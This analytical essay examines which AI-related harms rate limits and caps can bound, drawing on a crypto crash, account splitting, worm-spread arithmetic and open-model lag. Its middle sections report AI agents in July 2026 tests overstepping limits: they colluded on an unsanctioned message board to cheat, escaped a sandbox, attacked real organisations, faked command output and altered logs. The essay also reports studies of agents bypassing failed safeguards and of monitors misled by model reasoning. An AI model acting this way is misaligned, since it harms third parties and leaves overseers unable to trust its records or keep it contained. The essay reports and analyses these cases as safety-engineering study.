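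On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The S&P 500 fell 2.7 per cent that day, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. Trading in US shares halts only after a 7 per cent fall. Crypto prices fell much further than shares because many traders had borrowed heavily.

Suppose a trader puts up $1,000, borrows $9,000 and buys $10,000 worth of bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall in the price wipes out the trader's $1,000, so the exchange sells the bitcoin shortly before that point to protect the loan. This forced sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down and triggers the next borrower's liquidation. CME's five-second pause is meant to interrupt a similar chain of stop-loss orders. On 10 October several crypto exchanges also used "auto-deleveraging", which forcibly reduces customers' positions to limit further losses.

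Estimates of the liquidations differ almost fourfold. FTI Consulting puts them at more than $19 billion in about a day. Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging* counts just over $5 billion, about 17 times the usual daily amount, including more than $3.5 billion within one hour. Both figures measure the value of the positions that exchanges closed, which is more than the traders lost. In the example, the exchange closes a $10,000 position and the trader loses $1,000.

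The causes are also in dispute. USDe, a crypto token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to 65 cents on Binance, one of the largest exchanges, but held its value on most other exchanges. CoinGecko, which tracks crypto prices, reported that people still disagreed about whether this drop helped cause the crash or resulted from it. Nearly four months later, the largest exchanges were publicly blaming one another.

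The crypto crash is good evidence of how far forced selling can go without a halt. It is weaker evidence that a halt would have prevented the losses, since US shares kept falling after the halts of March 2020. It also does not show that traders chose crypto to avoid halts.

When a limit doesn't cover every trading venue, the remedy is a rule that binds all of them, like the price bands on US shares. This worked because one regulator could approve the rule for every US exchange. Nobody can do that for crypto exchanges around the world. An exchange that halts trading alone may even hurt its customers, who cannot sell while the price keeps falling elsewhere.

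An exchange can still check its prices against those on other exchanges before it forces a sale. If a trader has borrowed $7,000 against $10,000 in USDe, a price of 65 cents on that exchange cuts the tokens' value to $6,500 and triggers a sale. If the exchange used the median price across several exchanges, it would still value the tokens at about $10,000, and the trader would keep them. This protects against a false price on one exchange, but not against a fall on all of them.

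### How long a limit on a hosted model lasts

A company's limit on a model that runs on its own servers loses most of its value against deliberate misuse once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. How long the limit stays useful against such misuse therefore depends on how far published models are behind the company's model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

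If a company's model is the first with some dangerous ability, and the company blocks that ability from the first day, the block keeps it from the public for about four months. After that, an open model probably has the same ability without the block. The four months start when the ability first becomes available, so a company that takes two months to add the block gets only about two months of protection.

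The delay is useful if people use it to repair whatever the ability threatens. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in a common program, and every two months owners repair half of the computers that are still vulnerable. After m months, the share still vulnerable is 0.5^(m/2). The table applies this formula to several estimates of the lag.

| Estimate of the lag | Months | Months left if the limit comes two months late | Computers still vulnerable when an open model catches up |
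|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 | 1 | 35% |
| General ability, May 2026 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 | 4–5 | About 11% |
| General ability, if public tests understate the lag by half | 8 | 6 | 6% |

The first three estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The third matters most for the staged release of models that can find security flaws. It compares GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The last row is based on *How far behind are open models*, which compares private tests with public ones and argues that public tests make the gap look almost half its actual size. It also notes that some companies host open models badly, which could exaggerate the gap in private tests.

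A designer should use the estimate for the specific ability and plan for the shorter end of the range. The lag is an average over models and tasks, so an open model could match a particular ability much sooner. A second closed model without the limit would end the protection even earlier. But the best open models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a home computer took up to a year to match the frontier, so people without much money or skill may have to wait longer.

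A security fix can help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Defenders therefore gain much less from a head start if weeks pass between writing a fix and installing it.

These delays apply to people who want to do harm and can choose another model. A company that gives its own purchasing agent a card with a $300 limit has no reason to switch to a model without a cap, so a limit against accidents still works after an open model becomes equally capable.

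Limits on misuse are more durable when they are enforced on a system the harm has to pass through rather than on the model. If an email provider allows each customer 500 messages a day, the limit applies whichever model wrote them. A bank's daily transfer limit likewise applies whatever software a thief uses. These limits don't cover harms that pass through nobody's system. A person who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack faces no such limit until the attack begins, and may not face one even then.

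### Splitting the total into small pieces

US law has dealt with splitting for decades. Banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000 to the government. If the rule applied to each deposit separately, someone with $30,000 could avoid every report by making four deposits of $7,500.

The law closes this gap in two ways. A bank has to add up one person's cash deposits over a business day if it knows of them, so four deposits on Monday count as $30,000. If the person spreads them over four days, each day's total is still below the threshold, so the law also makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, even if the money was earned honestly.

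The $10,000 threshold triggers a report and does not cap deposits, but a designer of caps also has to choose how long a period to total. Totaling deposits over a longer period catches more splitting but also more ordinary customers. A shop that deposits $2,000 in cash a day passes $10,000 on the sixth day without hiding anything. The ban on splitting avoids this problem because it depends on intent, but a bank's software can only infer intent from patterns.

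A ban also relies on fear of punishment, which does nothing to stop a faulty program. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about access rules in general. The rules assume that people act at a limited speed and that consequences deter them, and neither is true of AI agents. *RATION* describes software that keeps running totals for each task an agent carries out. In one of its examples, a planted instruction makes an agent restart a service so often that nobody can use it. Each restart is allowed, so only a limit on the number of restarts prevents this.

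#### 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to use its models this way. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Together the companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

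Anthropic produced these figures about its competitors, in a text that also argues for export controls. It traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical records, and says other companies confirmed its conclusions in some cases. Just Security reports that three US developers described such campaigns that month, including OpenAI, which told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions. These statements support the general claim but not the exact figures.

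If the numbers are right, the average account had about 670 exchanges. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected it. A limit of 100 would have blocked most of its use, but also many genuine customers, and the companies could have opened more accounts. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Someone who wants Q exchanges under a cap of c per account needs Q/c accounts. If each account costs k dollars to set up, the total cost is k · Q/c. With a cap of 1,000, 16 million exchanges require 16,000 accounts, which cost $16,000 at $1 each or $800,000 at $50 each. Halving the cap and doubling the setup cost per account each double the total, but doubling the setup cost inconveniences existing customers much less.

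Splitting also affects the delay that limits on hosted models can provide. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, and Anthropic claims that such companies' rapid progress depends significantly on copying. If so, stopping the copying would make open models fall further behind. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and it is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers.

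#### Identity checks and pooled limits

Identity checks raise k. If every account needs a verified person or company, an honest customer has to verify only once, but someone who wants 16,000 accounts needs 16,000 identities. The service can then make all of a customer's accounts share one limit. If customers lie about their identity, the service can look for accounts that share a payment card or act at the same moments, and make those accounts share a limit too.

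Anthropic has built tools that look for coordinated accounts and strengthened checks on the account types fraudsters used most. It has also begun to share technical signs of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing matters because a copier who reaches the limit at one company can continue at the next.

None of this makes the total a hard limit. Criminals can buy stolen identities, and a large company can find thousands of real people willing to open accounts. Links between accounts also don't prove that the same person controls them. Students at a university may share a network address and send similar questions the night before an assignment is due, and a service that pools their accounts will cut them all off.

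The checks also have drawbacks for people who have done nothing wrong. The service has to collect identity documents, which thieves can steal, and it can link a person's questions to their name. That may keep a patient from asking about an illness, or a dissident from asking anything. People without the right documents lose access. If several companies share a pool, they have to exchange information about their customers.

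A service can reduce these drawbacks by asking for identity only above a small allowance. It then has to stop people from collecting many allowances, which it can do by capping the combined use of all unverified accounts. If the cap were 100,000 exchanges a day, copying 16 million exchanges through unverified accounts would take at least 160 days, however many accounts the copier opened. But a copier could use up the cap each morning, and the service would then have to turn away other unverified users or raise the cap.

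### When agents find another way

An aggregate cap works only if the party under the limit cannot change the count or reach the same goal by other means. In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents under test went beyond what their operators intended, and the operators noticed late.

The first was the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents in separate environments. Three investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents had set up an unsanctioned message board and used it to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

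The separate environments were supposed to keep n in the loss inequality at one. Once the agents could exchange messages, n could be as high as the number of agents running at the same time. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that more than 50 agents posted within a few hours of the first message.

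The records were unreliable too. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of those the investigators had, agents had deliberately faked a command's output. The cases they saw were easy to notice. Agents also changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not find that any had altered the source of the transcripts. A designer should therefore count an agent's actions from records the agent cannot write to.

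The investigation covered only one week. Greenblatt notes that it did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the breach went, and that agents had been using such message boards since May.

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

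AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert. But the actions had begun on 25 July and the alert came on the 28th, so T, which includes detection time, was about three days.

#### What agents do after a refusal

Most refusals are harmless, and a program that cannot finish a task normally stops or tries again. An AI agent can also look for another way to finish it, which is useful when a website is down but dangerous when the obstacle is a limit.

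In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks that required a protective step, such as making a backup before changing a file. When they made this step fail, the agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, or 16 per cent. When they made a random step fail instead, the agents went ahead without the protection in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so an operator who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

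A rate limit can make a protective step fail. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that must scan files before uploading them and shares its scanning allowance with other programs. If another program uses up the allowance, the service rejects the scan, but the agent can still upload the file.

Telling the agent why it may not continue is not enough to stop it. In a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents in 68 runs planned to continue unprotected after receiving genuine notice that the check had failed. Adding a check at the moment of the action worked. Agents lost the protection in 97 of 288 runs without this check and in none of 576 runs with it. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 per cent, and it applies only to the routes that the researchers' software controlled.

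Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop also helps. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents that faced a problem they could not solve with the means they were allowed, and found that every unsafe request came after the agent had seen enough evidence that it was blocked. When agents could report this and hand over the task, most of the unsafe requests disappeared. Unsafe requests remained in 29 runs, 24 of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A refusal should therefore come with an option to report the obstacle, while the hard limit stays in place for agents that do not use that option.

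A limit must also not loosen because an agent keeps exceeding it. The software in *RATION* blocks any action that breaks a limit the user has stated, such as a maximum amount per transfer. Its limits on the agent's general activity are softer. If an agent exceeds the usual number of actions for a task, the software prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 20 actions becomes 30, then 45, and about 152 after five warnings. This avoids constant interruptions, but an agent that keeps going can take any number of actions. An operator who wants to cap that number needs a second, fixed threshold.

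### The argument that the set-ups were to blame

The incidents of July 2026 happened in unusual conditions. The agents had instructions to attack computer systems, and AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI therefore stresses that no agent broke out of its test environment. It also found that some wrong instructions made the agent believe the task had no permitted solution. On this view, the failures reflect badly prepared tests and are weak evidence of how AI agents behave in ordinary use.

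Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, describing them as closer to operational failures. In four cases, three of which it disclosed on 30 July, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

Anthropic has since withdrawn that judgement. In a later assessment, it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faults the models for tending to explain away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious case and made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

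In a simulated version of that case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

The models' behavior explains why the harm happened, but the set-ups that made it possible matter more to someone designing a limit, because a limit has to hold whatever the agent tries. The argument covers the Hugging Face breach poorly, however. That environment was meant to be sealed, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, so correct settings would not have been enough. Misconfiguration is also ordinary, as the Knight Capital and Cloudflare cases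 show, so an operator cannot treat a test with an open connection as a rare exception.

### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, Fortune reported. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models. OpenAI now requires its strictest safeguards for all work with Astra and all hacking-related work, and in August it kept a significant number of these tasks paused until they had moved to the new environments.

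Anthropic had relied mostly on one layer, the settings of the test environment, and has added others. New software watches for attempts to leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers have to agree to several rules:

- There is no internet access unless the test needs it, and testers verify this before each test.
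- Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close supervision, without an internet connection.
- Testers confirm that the task has a permitted solution, because agents often look for forbidden ones when it does not.
- The instructions state what is off limits as a command, such as "You should not access the internet". In the July incidents, the models had been told that there was no access, which was false.

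AISI has made similar changes. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test.

The new blocking software is closer to prevention than to a bound, since it has to recognise a bad action. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches the behavior seen in the incidents, but its designers already knew about those cases. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of events is not independent of the agent, unlike a closed network connection, which blocks traffic whatever the agent concludes about its situation.

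## Testing which AI harms can be capped

Closing an AI agent's network connection keeps it from reaching other people's computers, but cannot undo the effect of an answer that somebody has already read. A limit that caps one harm completely may leave another uncapped, so a designer has to test each harm pathway separately.

### The test

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the harm pathway step by step, from the AI system's action to the damage.
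2. Find the last enforcement point, which is the last place where something other than the AI system can still refuse to let the harm continue.
3. Check the six conditions for a bound there: passage, measure, speed, stopping, independence and aggregation.
4. Enter a verdict and the condition that decides it.

"Capped" means the designer can state the most harm one failure can cause. "Capped in part" means a limit holds for some of the harm or some of the routes to it. "Not capped" means the only maximum anyone can state is everything exposed to the failure.

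Suppose a company's AI agent can read a list of 50,000 customers and send emails. In a leak, the agent reads the list and puts it in an email, the company's mail server sends the email, and the recipient copies the list. The mail server is the last enforcement point. Even if every email passes through it, a limit on the number of emails fails the measure condition because one email can contain the whole list, so the verdict is "not capped".

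A different design can change whether a harm can be capped. If the database lets the agent read no more than 100 records in total, one fault can expose at most 100 people. The harm to those people may last for years, but the company can say how many there are.

Designers can often repair passage, independence and aggregation by building the limit better. Measure, speed and stopping depend more on the harm itself.

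### Harm from a single action

One action did all the damage in the PocketOS deletion, so a rate limit could not have prevented it. A rate limit can only delay harms of this kind. Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day has a 63 per cent chance of causing a disaster on the first day (1 − 0.9999^10,000). A limit of 100 actions a day cuts the chance to about 1 per cent a day, but the cumulative chance still reaches 63 per cent after 100 days. The company has longer to find the fault, but the disaster is just as large. To cap it, the designer has to reduce h, the most harm that one action can do.

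### Harm that doubles faster than people react

With most faults, the harm grows in proportion to how long they run. If wrong payments go out at a steady rate, stopping them after two minutes instead of one roughly doubles the loss, but harm that copies itself grows much faster.

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer spread across the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had already released a fix. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the spread from records of internet traffic. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

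At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same researchers' technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. At that pace, a delay of t seconds multiplies the number by 2^(t/8.5), so a one-minute delay multiplies it by about 133. If a defence detected the worm when ten computers had it and took a minute to act, about 1,330 would have it by then. After another minute the formula gives almost 178,000, more than twice the number of infections the researchers counted.

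The table compares Slammer with Code Red, a worm of 2001 that doubled every 37 minutes.

| Delay before the stop | Growth of Slammer | Growth of Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.3 times | Under 1% |
| 30 seconds | 12 times | 1% |
| 1 minute | 133 times | 2% |
| 1 hour | Everything exposed | 3.1 times |

Reacting within an hour is fast enough to help against Code Red but far too slow for Slammer. Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues concluded that this reduced congestion without limiting the number of infections. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a channel that carried little other important traffic. If it had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself.

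Slammer's copies filled networks with traffic, which caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures even though the worm contained no instructions to destroy anything. After about three minutes, the copies had used so much network capacity that they slowed each other down.

The loss inequality treats n, the number of channels that act at once, as fixed. A worm increases n throughout the delay T, so T matters far more. Halving the delay from 60 to 30 seconds would halve the loss from steady payments, but it would cut Slammer's growth by more than 90 per cent. A designer who can accept no more than tenfold growth has 8.5 × log₂ 10, or about 28 seconds, to detect and stop such a worm, which is only enough time for an automatic halt.

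### Harm that spreads by itself

Stopping the first computer does not end the harm if it has already infected others. The total harm then depends on m, the average number of further cases each case causes.

One starting case causes m new cases on average. Each of those causes m more, which makes m² in the second round and m³ in the third. The expected total, including the starting case, is

**1 + m + m² + m³ + ... = 1/(1 − m), if m is below 1**

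If m is 0.5, each starting case leads to 2 cases in total. If m is 0.9, it leads to 10, and at 0.95 it leads to 20, so a small error in estimating m changes the total a lot as m approaches 1. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and only the exposed population limits the expected harm. If m is 2, each starting case leads to over 2,000 cases after ten rounds and over 2 million after twenty.

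These are averages, so some outbreaks will be larger. A limit that keeps m below 1 therefore bounds the expected total but does not guarantee a maximum.

#### Why slowing each copy may not be enough

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, showed that for a worm that tries addresses at random, m is the number of addresses each copy tries in its lifetime multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable computers. For Slammer, they assumed 120,000 vulnerable computers among about 4.3 billion addresses, or one in 35,791. To keep m below 1, each copy therefore has to try fewer than 35,791 addresses, regardless of how fast it tries them.

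In its early phase, an average copy of the Slammer worm tried to reach about 4,000 machines a second. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* had proposed a rate limit against fast-spreading programs in 2002. A normal computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while an infected one tries as many new machines as it can. Williamson's throttle therefore slows only connections to machines the computer has not contacted recently.

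If a throttle limits an infected computer to one new connection a second and does nothing else, the total number of connections depends on how soon somebody cleans the computer.

| Time until cleaned | Attempts | m | Expected total per starting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 18,000 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9 hours | 32,400 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 20 hours | 72,000 | 2.0 | No limit below everything exposed |

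The throttle slows each copy by a factor of 4,000 in every row, but it caps the expected total only if someone also stops each copy within about ten hours. Otherwise, the worm still reaches the same computers, but more slowly.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes software that limits how quickly a computer can connect to new machines. The computer can connect freely to the last five machines it contacted, while other connections wait in a queue that releases one each second. If the queue reaches 100, the software blocks all new connections. In a test, this stopped Nimda, a real worm, in under a second. An ordinary user who opens many new websites at once waits only briefly, because the queue rarely holds more than a handful of connections.

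The queue catches only fast worms. A worm that tries one new address every two seconds never fills the queue and passes 35,791 attempts after about 20 hours. Sellke and colleagues therefore proposed a cap on how many different addresses a computer may contact over several weeks. They calculated that with a cap of 10,000, a worm like Code Red would have a 99 per cent chance of infecting fewer than 360 computers. The actual outbreak infected about 360,000.

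Such a cap allows normal use only if vulnerable computers are rare. If a flaw existed in 100 million computers, one random address in 43 would be vulnerable, and the cap would have to be below 43 addresses. The calculation assumes worms choose addresses at random, so a worm that chooses its targets better would require a lower cap.

Leaving a few computers unprotected can also defeat the limit. In tests by Twycross and Williamson, fitting 75 per cent of machines with the throttle substantially reduced the spread. But suppose each unprotected computer infects 400 others before someone cleans it, as it would in about an hour at Slammer's early pace. With 75 per cent of machines protected, 100 of those 400 could pass the worm on, even if protected computers infected no others. To bring m below 1, the network's owner would have to protect more than 99.75 per cent of the machines.

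The throttle also runs on the computer it is supposed to restrain, so a program that takes over the whole computer may switch it off. The throttle is safer in the network equipment between computers, because an infected computer does not control that equipment.

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that pass on a harmful instruction. If each agent can write to ten others and 5 per cent of recipients obey and forward the message, m is 0.5. If forwarding were as common as obeying a planted instruction was in Mohammadi's test records (84 per cent), m would be about 1.7 even if each agent could write to only two others. Those records cover actions other than forwarding, so forwarding could be much rarer, but a company should measure the rate before letting thousands of agents write to one another.

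### Pathways an operator can cap

Mistaken payments pass the test most easily. The bank's check is the last point where a limit can be enforced, the amount of money measures the loss, and a refused payment does no harm. But the cap works only if a single limit covers the total paid by every agent from every account, for as long as a fault could last.

Trades need more care because a trade can lose more than its size. If an agent sells $10,000 worth of borrowed shares and their price triples, the firm has to pay $30,000 to buy them back and loses $20,000. The price could rise further, so the firm has to ban such sales or require the agent to buy protection against a rise. A cap on the firm's own losses also doesn't limit what other investors lose if its orders move the market, as Citigroup's did.

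An operator can cap the harm from deleted data by keeping copies that the agent cannot change. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) reports that in early 2026 an AI safety director at Meta watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore repeated commands to stop. Those commands could work only if the agent obeyed them. A control in the email service that refused further deletions would have worked whatever the agent did.

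Whether these losses can be capped therefore depends on whether the backups are independent of the agent. If the agent cannot reach the nightly copies, a sudden deletion destroys at most a day's work. To cap silent damage, the company also has to keep copies for longer than a fault can go unnoticed. If an agent corrupts a customer file and nobody opens it for 40 days, copies from only the past 30 days will all be corrupted. Keeping one copy from each month for a year would solve this cheaply.

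### Pathways that a limit caps in part

A company can limit how many messages its own agent sends, so it can easily cap an accident such as a wrong email to every customer. Deliberate fraud is harder to cap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing (fraudulent email). They therefore expect more from later defences, such as email filters and browser protections.

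If the fraudster is after money, the victim's bank is the last enforcement point. A transfer limit of $2,000 a day caps what one victim can lose in a day, but a thousand victims can together lose $2 million. Aggregation fails because each email provider and bank sees only part of the fraud, and nobody enforces a limit on the total.

Capping each firm's losses also fails when many firms use one faulty model. If 10,000 firms each cap their daily losses at $20,000, a single flaw can cost them $200 million in a day. That is the maximum only if every firm has a cap, and no firm can see the combined losses growing. A staged rollout doesn't help if nobody discovers the flaw until all the firms have the model.

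Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. They accept that an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they consider that concentration the larger problem. If the 10,000 firms were spread evenly over four models and only one had the flaw, the most they could lose in a day would fall to $50 million.

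Whether limits can cap the harm from self-spreading malicious code depends on who owns the network. A company can route every connection through equipment it controls and keep m below 1 for many worms, but nobody can install such limits on every computer on the internet. AI models that find and exploit new flaws may make worms harder to cap, because each additional flaw makes more computers vulnerable and lowers the number of attempts a limit can safely allow.

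### Pathways that no limit caps

A model might tell someone how to make a biological weapon. One answer may be enough, so a limit on the number of answers fails the measure condition. But after reading the answer, the person still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend stronger checks at these later steps, such as better screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

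Such screening is the last enforcement point, and it works whether the knowledge came from a model or a library. The harm is still rated "not capped", because screening is prevention and does not limit the harm if someone gets past it. If the weapon is contagious, the harm also continues after the attacker has stopped.

A developer can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how much data can leave its servers each day. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, copying them over the network takes at least 100 days, and the developer may notice the theft in that time. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

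Once a full copy of the model has been stolen or published, the stopping condition fails. Limits at banks and email providers still apply, but no single limit covers everything the model can do.

An agent acting outside its operator's control fails the independence condition, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The agents in that breach also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

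OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* stresses that the models lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that the main model was a research prototype not intended for release. Even if released products escape much less often, a designer cannot state a maximum harm that depends on the agent staying contained.

Limits that other organisations enforce, such as the balance on a prepaid card, still apply to an escaped agent. But an agent that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to pay for computing, and if it can copy itself, the harm depends on m again.

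| Harm pathway | Last enforcement point | Verdict | Condition that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken trade or payment | The bank's or broker's check | Capped | Aggregation: one total covers all agents and accounts |
| Deletion of data | The storage system | Capped | Independence: the agent cannot reach the copies |
| Mass automated messages | The victim's email provider or bank | Capped in part | Aggregation: nobody limits the total |
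| One faulty model used by many firms | Each firm's own limits | Capped in part | Aggregation: each firm caps only its own loss |
| Self-spreading malicious code | The network between computers | Capped in part | Stopping: m has to stay below 1 |
| Disclosure of dangerous biological knowledge | The supplier of materials | Not capped | Measure: one answer may be enough |
| Theft or publication of model weights | The exit from the developer's servers | Not capped | Stopping: copies keep working |
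| Agent outside its operator's control | Other organisations' systems | Not capped | Independence: the agent gets around its limits |

### How far ordinary safeguards reach

The last four verdicts in the table matter most in a wider dispute about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think the right approach to these risks is ordinary safety engineering, together with a society that can absorb shocks. Others think some harms would be too severe for people to learn from the first failure.

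#### The case for ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They want developers to borrow from existing engineering: circuit breakers, systems that fall back to a safe state, agents with no more access than they need, and actions that people can reverse. They cite the 2010 flash crash, which led to new trading halts, as an example of how regulation can follow a new use of automation.

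For harms that get through, they recommend resilience, the capacity to deal with damage and keep functioning. Their argument has several premises:

- Organisations give a system important powers only after it has worked reliably in less critical tasks.
- AI systems will not become much more capable than people who work with the help of AI, so people can stay in control.
- Most attacks have to pass through later steps, where defences can stop them whether or not the attacker used AI.
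- Restricting access to models gives little lasting protection, because open models are only months behind.

If these hold, a "not capped" verdict for stolen weights matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a published model can't be recalled, but they don't want society's safety to depend on keeping models secret. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, a physical material governments can control, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI.

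They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In such misalignment, an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, with disastrous results. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that had an estimated 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. On this view, the worst version of the last row in the table may be impossible.

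#### The case that some failures allow no second try

*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a world in which some level of technology almost certainly leads to the devastation of civilisation unless society changes fundamentally. In one example, tools for amateur biology become so good that anybody with basic training could kill millions of people.

This argument also holds only if a technology lets a few people do enormous damage, defences cannot contain that damage, and at least one person with access is willing to use the technology. Policing and international cooperation must also be too weak to stop that person beforehand. Bostrom concludes that stabilising such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

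The market recovered from the flash crash within minutes, and regulators could study what had happened and write better rules. But learning from failure does not work if the first failure destroys the society that would have learned from it, and making such failures rarer only postpones the problem. Suppose better screening cuts the chance of such an attack from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. Over a century, the chance of at least one attack falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, which is a great improvement but still intolerable if one attack is enough to destroy the society.

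Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the numbers in that example, since they argue that there are no similar past events from which to estimate AI risks. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has not seen data, for any of the harms people mention, that support the common claim that it is becoming easier for small groups to do great damage. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases, and notes that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable.

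The absence of a trend is weaker evidence about a new technology than about an old one. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. It adds that some of their policy conclusions may still be right, because defenders will need capable AI too.

#### Where the two sides disagree about the table

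Neither argument is a reason to change the verdicts on payments or deletion. For self-spreading code, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people brought the early internet worms under control with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers. They also admit that attackers had the advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk if this happened again. Slammer supports both points, because the internet recovered from it but human responses did nothing to limit how many computers it infected.

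The two sides disagree about whether later defences can move biological weapons from "not capped" to "capped in part". In the formula for spreading harm, if each case of a disease causes two others and public health measures prevent three-quarters of those, m falls from 2 to 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with 100 people reaches about 200. Resilience can therefore limit even a contagious harm, provided the measures work against that disease and begin early enough. Bostrom's argument requires a weapon against which such measures fail or start too late. Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate how quickly they could start.

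The events of July 2026 count against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises. They expected systems to prove reliable in less important tasks before they could affect anything important, but OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems during a test. The damage was limited, though, and the laboratories changed their procedures afterwards, which is the kind of learning from failure that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The incident also does not show that an escape would be catastrophic.

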